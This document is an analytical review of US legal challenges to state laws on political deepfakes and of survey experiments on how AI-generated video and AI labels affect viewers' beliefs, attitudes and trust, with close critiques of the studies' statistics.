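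Mendez rejected the comparison with defamation because AB 2839 covered material that was merely "reasonably likely" to cause harm, including harm to a candidate's electoral prospects, and the comparison with fraud because nobody had to show that a voter had relied on the fake or suffered an injury. He also thought the required label would spoil parody. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) takes its headline from that part of the ruling. He found the law too vague as well. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a running case history by Kohls's lawyers, California could not say whether Kohls's Harris video was illegal.

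Mendez suggested that fact-checking and replies from opponents would do less damage to free speech, but these can come too late. Volunteers' notes on X usually take hours to appear, and corrections seldom reach everyone who saw the original. A fake released the night before a vote could mislead voters before anyone answered it. But AB 2839 applied for 180 days and let any recipient sue, so it went far beyond the last-minute hoaxes that best justify a ban.

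Mendez had struck down the platform law, AB 2655, earlier that August (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. Kohls's lawyers summarise their brief as a defence of the ruling on AB 2655, so it is unclear whether the state is also trying to revive AB 2839. Their case history, which runs to March, lists no decision on the appeal.

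After a judge blocked California's law targeting deepfake campaign ads, a separate state law still required candidates and political committees to disclose AI in their ads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). In August 2026, legislators were trying again to regulate AI-generated campaign content, according to The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026).

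Wiley Rein attributes the defeats of the California law and a similar one in Hawaii to their lack of an exemption for satire. That was only part of the problem in California, where parody was legal if its maker labeled it. Oregon's law exempts satire without a label, covers both flattering and hostile fakes, and requires only a disclosure, so it avoids several of the faults Mendez found. It would still face the objection that the government is telling people what to say.

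### Montana's disclaimer law

A Montana ruling shows that a disclaimer law can fail too. Dan Bartel and a political committee, Accountability in State Government, sent out AI-generated mailers without the notice state law requires on negative ads, then sued after complaints. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* sets out their case that the law discriminates by viewpoint, forces people to publish the government's wording and is so vague that officials could use it against opponents.

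In KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, Chris Gallus, who enforces the state's campaign rules, said he planned to dismiss the complaints. He had concluded that the mailers were satire and didn't need a disclaimer. The plaintiffs were not satisfied, because the dismissal would settle only three old complaints and Bartel planned to send more mailers.

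In September, Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. MediaPost's headline, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), is more cautious. Watters restricted enforcement of the law less than seven weeks before the midterms, and Ambarian (2026) warned in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* that voters might see more AI ads as a result.

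### Minnesota, where the ban is still in force

Minnesota's ban has survived so far, but for procedural reasons. X sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in 2025. According to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025), X argued that the law violated the constitutional rights to free speech and due process and conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post. The court paused the constitutional claims because Kohls and a Republican state representative, Mary Franson, were already challenging the same law in another case.

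On 2 December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed the Section 230 claim, MediaPost reported in *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. According to FindLaw, a legal information site, she found that X had no standing to bring the claim before any prosecution, meaning X had not shown that the ban threatened it with a real legal injury. The free-speech claim survived but remained on hold.

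In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused Franson and Kohls's request to suspend the ban during their lawsuit because Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Neither decision settled whether Minnesota may ban political deepfakes. A ban on sharing that depends on intent to influence an election looks vulnerable to Mendez's reasoning, but his ruling doesn't bind courts in Minnesota. The state can also point out that its law requires people to know they are sharing a deepfake.

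### Proposals in Congress

No federal law specifically regulates AI in political ads. Dale reports that such a law has some bipartisan support but faces resistance on free-speech grounds. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, called for national protections after the Talarico ad.

In October 2026 Representative Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, proposed the Securing Elections from AI Deception Act. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, it would require simulated or altered video or audio of candidates to carry either the words "AI Disclaimer" or a symbol containing "AI", modelled on the copyright sign. A standard mark would be harder to hide in a joke than the Independence Institute's disclaimer, and much shorter than the notices Kohls objected to. Courts would probably still ask whether the government can require it on parody.

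### Do the laws change what campaigns post?

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, at the University of Washington, tried to measure this. They listed 12,977 candidates for Congress, governor, state attorney general, state legislatures and mayor between 2023 and 2025, and searched whatever candidate websites, X accounts and campaign emails they could find. They collected about 30,000 pieces of text and 104,562 images, but no video.

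The researchers used Pangram, a commercial detector, on the text and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on the images. The software classed 7.6 percent of the text samples and 6.1 percent of the images as involving AI. They then gave each candidate a score from 0, for no detected AI, to 1. Average scores rose between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and both chambers of state legislatures. But only two states held regular legislative elections in 2025, compared with 44 in 2024, so the candidates in the two years are not directly comparable.

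Only one campaign website disclosed that it contained AI-generated content. Two of the researchers also examined 505 X posts with images that the software had flagged, and found no AI notice from the candidate or the platform. By comparison, 27 percent of the AI ads in the Wesleyan Media Project's October count had disclaimers.

The image figures need caution. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 images from an earlier study, half of them AI-generated. It wrongly flagged about 18 real images as AI-generated, which is 5.2 percent of all the images but roughly 10 percent of the 170 real ones.

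The software flagged only 6.1 percent of the campaign images, so its false-alarm rate must have been lower there than in the test, but many of the flagged images could still be false alarms. If so, some of the 505 posts had no AI notice because their pictures were real. The test also suggests that the software missed about a third of the AI images.

To test the laws, the researchers compared candidates' scores before and after a state's law took effect with scores in other states in the same years. They adjusted for party, incumbency, funding and the district's political lean. A negative number in the table means less detected AI under a law.

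| Candidates | Estimated difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All offices | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal (144 candidates) | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

This explains why the paper's abstract reports no measurable reduction while its introduction mentions modestly less AI in federal races. The abstract gives the overall result, and the introduction gives the result for federal candidates, the only group whose interval excludes zero. That interval only just excludes zero, and it is one of four comparisons. The estimate for state candidates is not much smaller, so the figures don't show that the laws work only on federal candidates. A simpler model in the same paper found more AI content in states with laws, 5.7 percent more under disclosure rules and 14.8 percent more under bans. The researchers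 say that none of this is evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

The test also measures AI-written text, which the laws mostly don't regulate. A campaign that uses a chatbot to write its candidate's biography raises its score without breaking any rule on deceptive deepfakes. Labeling a deepfake correctly doesn't change a campaign's score. Because the study doesn't include video, it can't show whether the laws have deterred ads like the one against Talarico.

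### Nobody to protect in the food-stamp clips

Even if well enforced, these laws would have done little about the food-stamp videos. Texas's ban requires intent to hurt a candidate or influence an election. California's AB 2839 covered fakes of candidates, elected officials, election officials and voting equipment. The woman in the Atlanta clip did not fall into any of these categories, and she did not mention an election. A right-of-publicity law wouldn't have helped either, because it lets real people sue over the use of their own likeness, and she did not depict a real person.

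Oregon's law comes closer, because it also covers ballot measures. If a campaign against a measure to expand food aid showed an invented woman boasting that she sells her benefits, the ad would be a campaign communication, and a reasonable person might well believe that she was "a real individual". But the state would have to explain how the clip differed from an original, and there is no original. Wisconsin's law, as Gueorguieva and colleagues quote it, covers communications about "political or social issues", but only those made to influence an election. A TikTok account that posts such clips for views would probably fall outside both laws.

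A state could try to write a broader law against realistic fakes of invented people. But it could no longer compare the law to defamation, because there would be no identifiable victim, and it would have to define which fictional characters are deceptive. Mendez rejected AB 2839 even though it protected named candidates in an election, where he accepted that the state had a compelling interest.

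## Experiments on whether fake political video changes what viewers believe

State lawmakers who restricted political deepfakes assumed that a fake video can turn voters against a candidate. Survey experiments can test that assumption by randomly assigning people to watch different material and comparing their answers.

A fake political video can affect viewers in four ways, which news reports often fail to distinguish. A Texan who watches the synthetic James Talarico may believe that he recorded the speech, like him less, decide to vote for Ken Paxton, or conclude that she can't trust any video in the news. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, a viewer who already disliked Talarico can believe the video is real and still vote as she had planned, and one who spots the fake may start to doubt real clips.

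### A fictional ballot measure

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 have used recent AI video on political subjects. The most fully described appears in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, by Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) at Utah Valley University. They surveyed a politically representative sample of 632 Americans. Everyone read a ballot initiative on federal housing assistance, which the researchers invented to avoid stirring strong feelings. Participants said how they would vote, why, and how firmly they held that view. The researchers sorted them into supporters, opponents and undecided, then randomly showed each person one of four videos, in which a real or AI-generated speaker argued for or against the initiative.

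According to TechBuzz News (2026), the team filmed two colleagues reading the same text, then used AI software to give one of them the other's face and voice. This took a weekend on an old student laptop, with open-source and low-cost software. The clips were made by face-swapping rather than text-to-video, and viewers had no earlier impression of the person on screen.

After watching the video, participants answered the voting questions again and rated the speaker. The researchers told them only afterward that the video might be synthetic, and asked them to judge it on a scale from "definitely deepfake" to "definitely real". This order strengthens the design because people scrolling through a feed aren't usually looking for fakes.

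The researchers found no statistically significant difference in opinion change between people who saw a real speaker and people who saw a synthetic one. They concluded that deepfakes influenced potential voters "just as effectively as real media". That conclusion goes further than the design allows, because every participant watched a video. People sometimes change their answer when asked the same question twice, so the researchers needed a group that watched nothing to show how much of the change came from the videos. They also used the absolute size of each change, so someone who moved from yes to no after a video in favour of the initiative counted the same as someone it had persuaded. The result could mean that both kinds of video worked or that neither did. The published summary gives no margin of error for the comparison, and the researchers didn't contact anyone later to find out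 how long any effect lasted.

The findings on detection are clearer. Participants were no more suspicious of the AI videos than of the real ones. Of those who watched an AI video, 16.4 percent called it a deepfake, 58.7 percent thought it was real and the rest were unsure. Across all 632 participants, 19.3 percent answered "deepfake", so if about half saw each kind of video, roughly 22 percent of those who watched a real one called it a deepfake.

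These numbers changed as news outlets reported them. KUER's *Think you can spot a deepfake?* (2026) reported that only 16 percent of test subjects could tell a real video from an imitation. But each participant saw just one video, and the 16 percent applies only to those who saw a fake. TechBuzz News turned the 16 percent into an 84 percent chance of believing a deepfake, which counts the quarter of viewers who were unsure as believers.

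### Believing that the event happened

The best-known earlier experiment compared a fake video with the same story in other forms. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger surveyed 5,724 Americans in the autumn of 2020. Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake, an audio recording, a text story or a skit by an impersonator. Other participants saw an attack ad or no fake.

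Gillian Murphy and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 443 people in Ireland for *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025). They asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing deepfakes he could of Simon Harris, a leading government politician, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. Each participant saw one fake story between two true ones and said whether they remembered the event. Hedrih (2025) reports the results in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat plain text*.

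| Version | Thought the Warren scandal was real (early figures in Nieman Lab) | Said they remembered the Irish scandal (Hedrih) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 43% | 6% |
| Audio | 48% | 14% |
| Video | 47% | 14%, or 25% for a version made with a paid tool |

The American figures vary little across formats, and Barari, Lucas and Munger concluded in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* that a deepfake is about as credible as the same misinformation in text or audio. The Irish figures are lower, probably because remembering an event is a stricter test than thinking it likely. They also rise with the quality of the fake, but the step from 14 to 25 percent is suggestive at best because the researchers split 443 people among several versions. When the researchers asked at the end which stories were false, more than three-quarters of participants picked the fake one, and a third also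 picked a true one.

Experiments on genuine political video have had similar results. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,609 Americans a video, its transcript or nothing. One experiment used 48 political ads, and the other used 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. MIT News' *Is watching believing?* reported in 2021 that people were modestly more likely to believe that something had happened when they saw it than when they read about it. Video's advantage in changing attitudes and behaviour was only a third as large. David Rand, one of the researchers, added that video might still have more influence outside an experiment, because it catches the eye of people who would scroll past text.

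*Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, covers two sets of experiments in which people found misinformation more vivid and credible as a deepfake than as text, with or without a photograph.

Credibility ratings can also mislead. Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber, in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, read the open-ended answers of 601 people who had watched one of three political deepfakes. Viewers who distrusted the plausible one mostly said the politician was insincere, which means they believed the politician had made the speech but doubted that he or she meant it. Their low credibility ratings would make it look as if they hadn't been fooled.

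### What a few points on a rating scale mean

Barari and colleagues also asked people to rate Warren on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In the early results that Nieman Lab quoted, people who saw the fake video rated her 4.53 points lower than people who saw no fake. The reported statistics imply a margin of error that puts the gap at roughly one to eight points.

If 1,000 people watch the video and their ratings of Warren fall by 4.5 points on average, the drop could be spread evenly or concentrated among a few viewers. If everyone lowered their rating by 4.5 points, somebody who gave her 80 now gives her 75.5 and still likes her. If 910 people didn't change their rating and 90 lowered theirs by 50 points, she has lost up to 90 supporters.

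If everyone moved by the same 4.5 points, and 50 is the line between liking and disliking her, only people who started between 50 and 54.5 would cross it. If ratings were spread evenly over the scale, that would be 45 people in 1,000. Ratings of famous politicians tend to cluster near the ends, so the true number would probably be smaller. If only one voter in ten saw the clip, the figure would fall from 45 to between four and five per 1,000 voters. That could matter in a very close race if all of them also changed their vote, which is a strong assumption.

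In the figures Nieman Lab quoted, people who saw the deepfake rated Warren 2.94 points lower than people who had read a headline, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The same figures imply that text alone lowered her rating by only about 1.6 points. Nieman Lab wrote that the viewers didn't think any worse of her than the readers did, but the experiment didn't show that the damage was equal. It also didn't prove that video does more damage than text.

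Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially harmed politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Her experiment had 2,085 participants and used several fakes, so the result depends less on the peculiarities of a single clip. Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart (2025), in *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?*, tested genuine footage taken out of context. People found it no more credible than text, but it could still lower support for the politician shown. These results suggest that when video has an extra effect, it is more on how people feel about a politician than on what they believe.

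### How long the dislike lasts

In 2021, Michael Hameleers and three colleagues ran the experiment they later published as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). According to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), they recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. They questioned participants at the start, two days later, and again three days after that.

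In experiments in the United States and the Netherlands, participants watched either a genuine political address or a deepfake. The American fake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Voice actors imitated both politicians. People rated the fakes as far less believable than the genuine addresses, yet those who saw a fake thought worse of the politician. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters, since opponents already thought poorly of them. In the United States, seeing the fake a second time lowered opinions further but did not make it more believable.

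Most of the harm was gone by the last survey. This is encouraging, but the experiment had stopped showing participants the clips, and viewers may keep seeing such videos during a campaign. A group like Citizens for Sanity can post six videos in a few days, and reuploads can keep one circulating for months.

Corrections had mixed results. In one experiment, a fact-check shown straight after the video made people less likely to believe it but did not repair the politician's reputation. Dan found that journalists' fact-checks did reduce the harm. The clips may explain the difference, since a correction can clear a politician of taking a bribe but can't easily remove the memory of a familiar face saying something hateful.

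### Disliking someone because of a clip known to be fake

Paxton released a realistic ad in which a synthetic Talarico delivers partly reworded versions of his own remarks. Shortly afterward, Cailin O'Connor suggested to Axios that viewers' dislike can persist after they learn a clip is fake.

Petrova's headline presents the experiment by Hameleers and colleagues as proof of this, but the averages aren't enough to show it. Most participants doubted the clips and the average rating of the politicians fell, but these may not be the same people. A minority who fully believed the clips could have produced the whole drop, much like the 90 people in the Warren example. Some of the doubters may also have meant that the politician was insincere. The fact-check result is better support for O'Connor, because corrections reduced belief but not dislike. If only belief caused the dislike, both should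 have fallen.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes a more direct test, in which everybody was told beforehand that the video was fake. O'Connor's idea is plausible, but none of these experiments used a clip as silly as the *Sound of Music* ad. That ad might make viewers think less of Talarico, or less of the people who made it.

### Votes and policy views

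There is less evidence that fakes change votes, and it comes from what people say in surveys. In the Irish experiment, the paid-tool deepfake cut people's willingness to vote for Harris by 23 percent and a fake audio recording cut it by 31 percent, according to Hedrih. The study's abstract puts the largest drop at "up to 20%". These percentages measure the drop in how strongly people agreed that they would vote for him, not how many voters he lost. The fakes about McDonald had no effect on voting intentions, so the effect seems to depend a lot on the story and the target.

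The researchers followed up with 300 people a week later, after telling participants which stories were false, and they describe the follow-up as confirmation that this explanation worked. Hedrih presents it as a check on whether the effects persisted, but it can't show how long an uncorrected fake would have gone on affecting people.

Policy views seem harder to shift. Americans who watched the fake Pelosi video did not become more sympathetic to the Capitol riot. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preregistered experiment on foreign policy, compared an AI-generated video with a long text, a long text with AI images and a short text. The video moved opinions about as much as the plain long text and slightly less than the text with images. The experiment tested whether video improves the scenarios that researchers use in surveys, so it did not try to pass the clip off as news. It is still one of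 the few direct measurements of what a recent AI video adds to the same message in writing.

The Reuters article in which strategists called AI campaign ads effective also cited Momeni's *Artificial Intelligence and Political Deepfakes* (*Journal of Creative Communications*, 2025), which analyses the comments under a single Instagram deepfake of Hillary Clinton. Like the comments under the food-stamp clips, these comments can't show that anyone's opinion changed, and they have nothing to do with campaign ads in 2026.

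### Trusting the news and the government less

Viewers can also lose trust in institutions that don't appear in the clip. In *False failures, real distrust*, researchers showed people in the United States and Singapore a deepfake of an infrastructure failure. Americans who saw it scored an average of 3.48 on a scale of distrust in government, against 3.19 for those who didn't. A randomly chosen American who had seen the deepfake would be more distrustful than one who hadn't about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the video had no effect. In Singapore there was no difference between the groups. The study had only about 300 people in each country, and the American result only just reached statistical significance, so the contrast between the countries needs to be replicated.

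*Can deepfakes manipulate us?* cites an experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick in which deepfakes promoted mistrust of news on social media. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) tested a related effect with 100 people in *Seeing Is Not Believing*. One group watched videos that the researchers clearly disclosed as AI-generated, the other watched human-made ones, and then both watched more human-made videos. The group that started with AI videos was more doubtful about the authentic videos and less confident in its own judgement. The sample was small and the study wasn't about politics, but the result suggests that even disclosed AI video may make viewers more doubtful of real footage that follows it in a feed.

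### Telling AI video from real footage

Recent tests of whether people can identify AI-generated video give very different success rates, mostly because they use different clips and questions. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real, and asked whether each was real or AI-generated. Participants could replay the clips as often as they liked. They were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They correctly identified clips made by animating a still image 79 percent of the time, but clips that Google's Veo 3 made from text only 43 percent of the time. The researchers had chosen the best of several attempts for each AI clip, as someone trying to fool viewers would.

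In a study by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants called about 57 percent of the AI clips and 36 percent of the real ones synthetic, or slightly less than half of all the clips they saw. These averages don't support the study's conclusion that viewers lean towards suspecting AI. Among the real clips, participants judged only nature scenes to be synthetic more often than not.

In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people each judged 20 clips and were right 75.3 percent of the time. Most of the fakes were real videos that had been partly altered or restyled in ways that were easy to see, and people had more trouble with clips from Google's older Veo 2. None of the clips was a political speech. People did far worse in the Utah experiment, where they watched someone argue a political case without knowing to look for fakes.

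Among Utah participants who were very or extremely confident in their verdict on a synthetic video, 58 percent were wrong and 16 percent were right, nearly the same as for everyone who saw one. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney on health, environmental and entertainment topics, and found that people who overrated their ability to spot AI were more willing to share videos. This is a correlation, and people who like sharing videos may also think well of their own judgement.

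Articles about deepfakes also cite two much lower figures for how well people detect them. The website Lenz quotes two pages from 2026 saying that people detect only 24.5 percent of high-quality fake videos. That figure almost certainly comes from a 2020 paper by Pavel Korshunov and Sébastien Marcel, which Sarfraz and colleagues cite for the finding that good deepfakes confused viewers in 75.5 percent of cases. It is therefore six years old, predates text-to-video tools and describes only the better fakes of that time. The other figure, from the identity-verification company iProov, is that 0.1 percent of people could identify every real and fake item correctly. This is a strict test, because someone who is right 70 percent of the time has less than one chance in a thousand of judging 20 items in a row correctly.

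### How far the older results carry over

Most evidence on how deepfakes affect attitudes comes from videos made between 2020 and 2023. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, give a reason to think that studies of these videos understate the problem. In 2023 experiments, they replaced the face or voice of a presenter in an educational video about viruses. The visible and audible flaws made people rate the message as less credible, though they learned about as much from it. Newer tools leave fewer flaws, so a deepfake of Pelosi made today would probably convince more people than the one from 2021. Better imitation won't help much if the script is absurd, however, and the extreme speeches that Hameleers and colleagues wrote probably did much to give their fakes away.

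Better image quality may matter less for persuasion. Wittenberg and colleagues used genuine recordings, and no AI clip can look more real than those. If real video is only slightly more persuasive than a transcript, better image quality alone can't give synthetic video a large advantage over a written lie. The comparison isn't exact, because their ads and Covid clips didn't invent shocking scenes. But the greater change since 2021 is likely to be in how many fakes people see, and none of these experiments showed people a steady stream of them for weeks.

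### Older viewers

Reporters often write that AI ads fool older people more. McLaughlin (2026) argued this in *Why deepfake political ads are fooling older Americans*, published in The Washington Times after the "throuple" ad against Thomas Massie, and Gerbo (2026) sets out the evidence in an accompanying video report. Researchers at the University of Florida told the paper that older adults are more inclined to assume that what they see is true, and that a polished video feels authentic because it is easy for an ageing brain to process. Gerbo also cites data from the 2016 election showing that Facebook users aged 65 and over shared about seven times as much false information as those aged 18 to 29.

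None of this tests AI video. Sharing a link to a fake news site is different from being fooled by a clip, and 2016 came before realistic synthetic video. Gerbo also mentions that older people who are analytical or good with technology can spot manipulated material. Among the experiments that showed people video, Wittenberg and colleagues found no significant differences by age, and Amacher and colleagues found that no age group had a meaningful advantage in spotting fakes. Only about 300 people watched an AI video in the Utah study, so it could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points between age groups and isn't strong evidence that they are equal.

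Older people may see more of this material, since Geeth Sooriyapura's trainees targeted them and most of Victoria Foster's viewers were over 55. If two age groups are equally easy to fool and one sees ten times as many fakes, that group will end up with more false beliefs.

### Invented people, and clips that suit the viewer's side

Every fake in the experiments on attitudes showed a politician, an event, or a speaker making an argument. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment in which researchers showed people an AI clip of an invented welfare recipient or migrant and then asked what they thought of the group. The Fox News story and most of the British pages relied on this kind of video.

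The nearest evidence comes from two experiments that the psychologists Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett published in 1980. In the first, people read a vivid magazine-style portrait of an irresponsible woman who had been on welfare for many years. The researchers told some readers that such a long stay was typical and others that it was very unusual. Both groups had harsher views of welfare recipients than people who hadn't read the portrait, and being told how typical she was made little difference. The second experiment, which used a videotaped interview of a supposed prison guard, gave similar results for views of prison guards.

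This fits the food-stamp clips well. Publishing the real average benefit may do little to change the mind of someone who has just watched a woman boast about selling hers. But the 1980 readers had no reason to think the woman they read about was made up. Learning that a person doesn't exist is a stronger correction than learning that she is unusual, and it might work better.

Evidence on partisans is also indirect. Barari and colleagues considered their results consistent with motivated reasoning, in which people doubt material that reflects badly on their own side. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found something similar in Sudan, in comments on a deepfake recording in which the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Only 10.3 percent of the comments raised the question of AI. Most people who rejected the recording did so because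 its message clashed with their politics, and some who accepted it reinterpreted it to fit their views.

Commenters are self-selected, and in Sudan's civil war they had more at stake than American TikTok users do. Still, if people judge a clip by whether it suits their side, that would explain why Chris Nelson stood by the fake video of Byron Donalds after PolitiFact told him where it came from. The average effects in these experiments would then be a poor guide to how partisan audiences respond. A clip that mostly convinces people who already agreed with it will change few opinions, but it will leave those people with another false memory.

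## Experiments on what an AI label does to viewers

People who call for AI labels usually assume that viewers will discount a video once they know it is fake. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, psychologists at the University of Bristol, tested this assumption in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, published in January 2026, describes the experiments. In each one, participants watched a video in which someone appeared to confess to wrongdoing, then said whether they thought the person was guilty.

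The first two experiments, with American participants, used a 60-second clip of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting that he took a bribe. The clip appears to have been secretly filmed in a bar. To make the deepfake, the researchers recorded one actor and replaced his face with another's. The third experiment, with British participants, used a two-minute clip of a fictional vegan influencer admitting that somebody saw her eating a burger. A generative tool produced it after training on three minutes of footage of an actor.

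Before the clip, some participants read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a general warning ("Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos") or none. In the first two experiments, a control group watched a genuine recording with slot-machine noise over the incriminating words. Participants rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with "impossible to say" in the middle, and explained their answers. The table shows how many judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

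| Experiment | Fake, no warning | Fake, general warning | Fake, specific warning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bribe) | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| 2 (bribe) | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3 (burger) | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% | Not tested |

The specific warning clearly reduced the fake's effect. In the second experiment, Carter's average guilt rating was −0.29 in the control group, 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 with the specific warning. The fake therefore raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 with the specific one, a reduction of a little over 60 percent. Using the percentages in the table, the reduction was about half. Both estimates are rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people.

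But much of the effect remained, even among people who accepted that the video was fake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who read the warning said the clip was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still relied on its content to conclude that Carter was guilty. People who read the warning also thought he was less suitable for public office than the control group did.

This is harder to interpret because Carter is fictional. Some participants may have answered as they would about a film character, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested it. Participants also knew almost nothing else about Carter, whereas most Texans who saw the synthetic video of James Talarico could weigh it against months of news coverage.

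The general warning lowered guilt ratings almost as much as the specific one did, but it didn't make people more likely to think the clip was a deepfake. It also lowered guilt ratings among people who watched the genuine confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings, which seem to make people doubt video of any kind.

Clark and Lewandowsky later joined a larger test of specific warnings, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026). Its two experiments each had 1,250 British adults. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched an AI-generated podcast clip in which a woman says she saw a local politician drive away from the scene. This clip is closer to the food-stamp clips, because the woman doesn't exist and the harm falls on somebody else. The warning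 called the clip a deepfake and added that "the content is likely to be false". It lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but people who had read it still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no clip did.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with old fraud convictions. Even together, the warning and the fraud convictions removed only about half of the clip's effect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people want a complete account of an event, so if a correction rules out one culprit without naming another, they keep relying on the discredited story. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

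### Labels about process and labels about harm

Researchers distinguish process labels, which describe how a video was made, from harm labels, which warn that it may mislead people. The process label "AI-generated" fits a harmless cartoon as well as a fake confession, while the harm label "misleading" also fits genuine footage with a false caption.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared several labels in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and the rest saw it with one of the labels.

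Every label lowered belief in the post's claim. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. This would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th percentile. "False" lowered belief by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label that combined "AI-generated" with a warning that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34, which would move someone from the middle to about the 37th percentile.

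In both experiments, the label "AI-generated" on its own had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. Labels that didn't mention AI reduced people's stated willingness to share and like posts in the first experiment, but the differences in the second were smaller and often not significant. The evidence that harm labels reduce sharing is therefore suggestive, and it rests on what people said they would do.

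Participants found the label "AI-generated" more useful than "misleading" for understanding how an image was made. But in the second experiment, they also rated it more useful for telling whether the content was true, even though the label doesn't address that.

### What happens to true material

Wittenberg and colleagues couldn't tell whether the labels made people more accurate or merely more doubtful, because they showed only misleading posts. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, distinguished these effects by showing 24 posts to each of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels, another saw every AI image labelled, and a third group saw labels with mistakes.

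The labels helped a little with the posts they are meant for, false claims beside AI images. People rejected these claims 84.9 percent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 percent when it didn't. But the groups shown labels were also less likely to believe true claims beside AI images, and more likely to believe false claims beside human-made images. Overall, they were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, a difference that was only just statistically significant. They seem to have assumed that claims with labeled images were false and that the rest were true.

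The loss of belief in true claims may matter little for news now, because few outlets illustrate stories with realistic AI images. The researchers had to create most of their true posts with such images by rewriting the captions of false ones. But the loss harms people who use AI openly. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted somebody less after that person disclosed using AI. One creator she interviewed had not disclosed AI edits to magazine images, partly because they seemed minor, and worried that a label would make viewers scroll past. If honest creators lose viewers by disclosing, fewer will disclose, and platforms will depend more on their own detection.

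The Debrief reports that researchers found AI disclosure made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. The misinformation result conflicts with the two image studies, so a label's effect may depend on the content it accompanies.

### Written arguments and fake recordings

Two large experiments on written political material found that labels had little or no effect on opinions. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies moved by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

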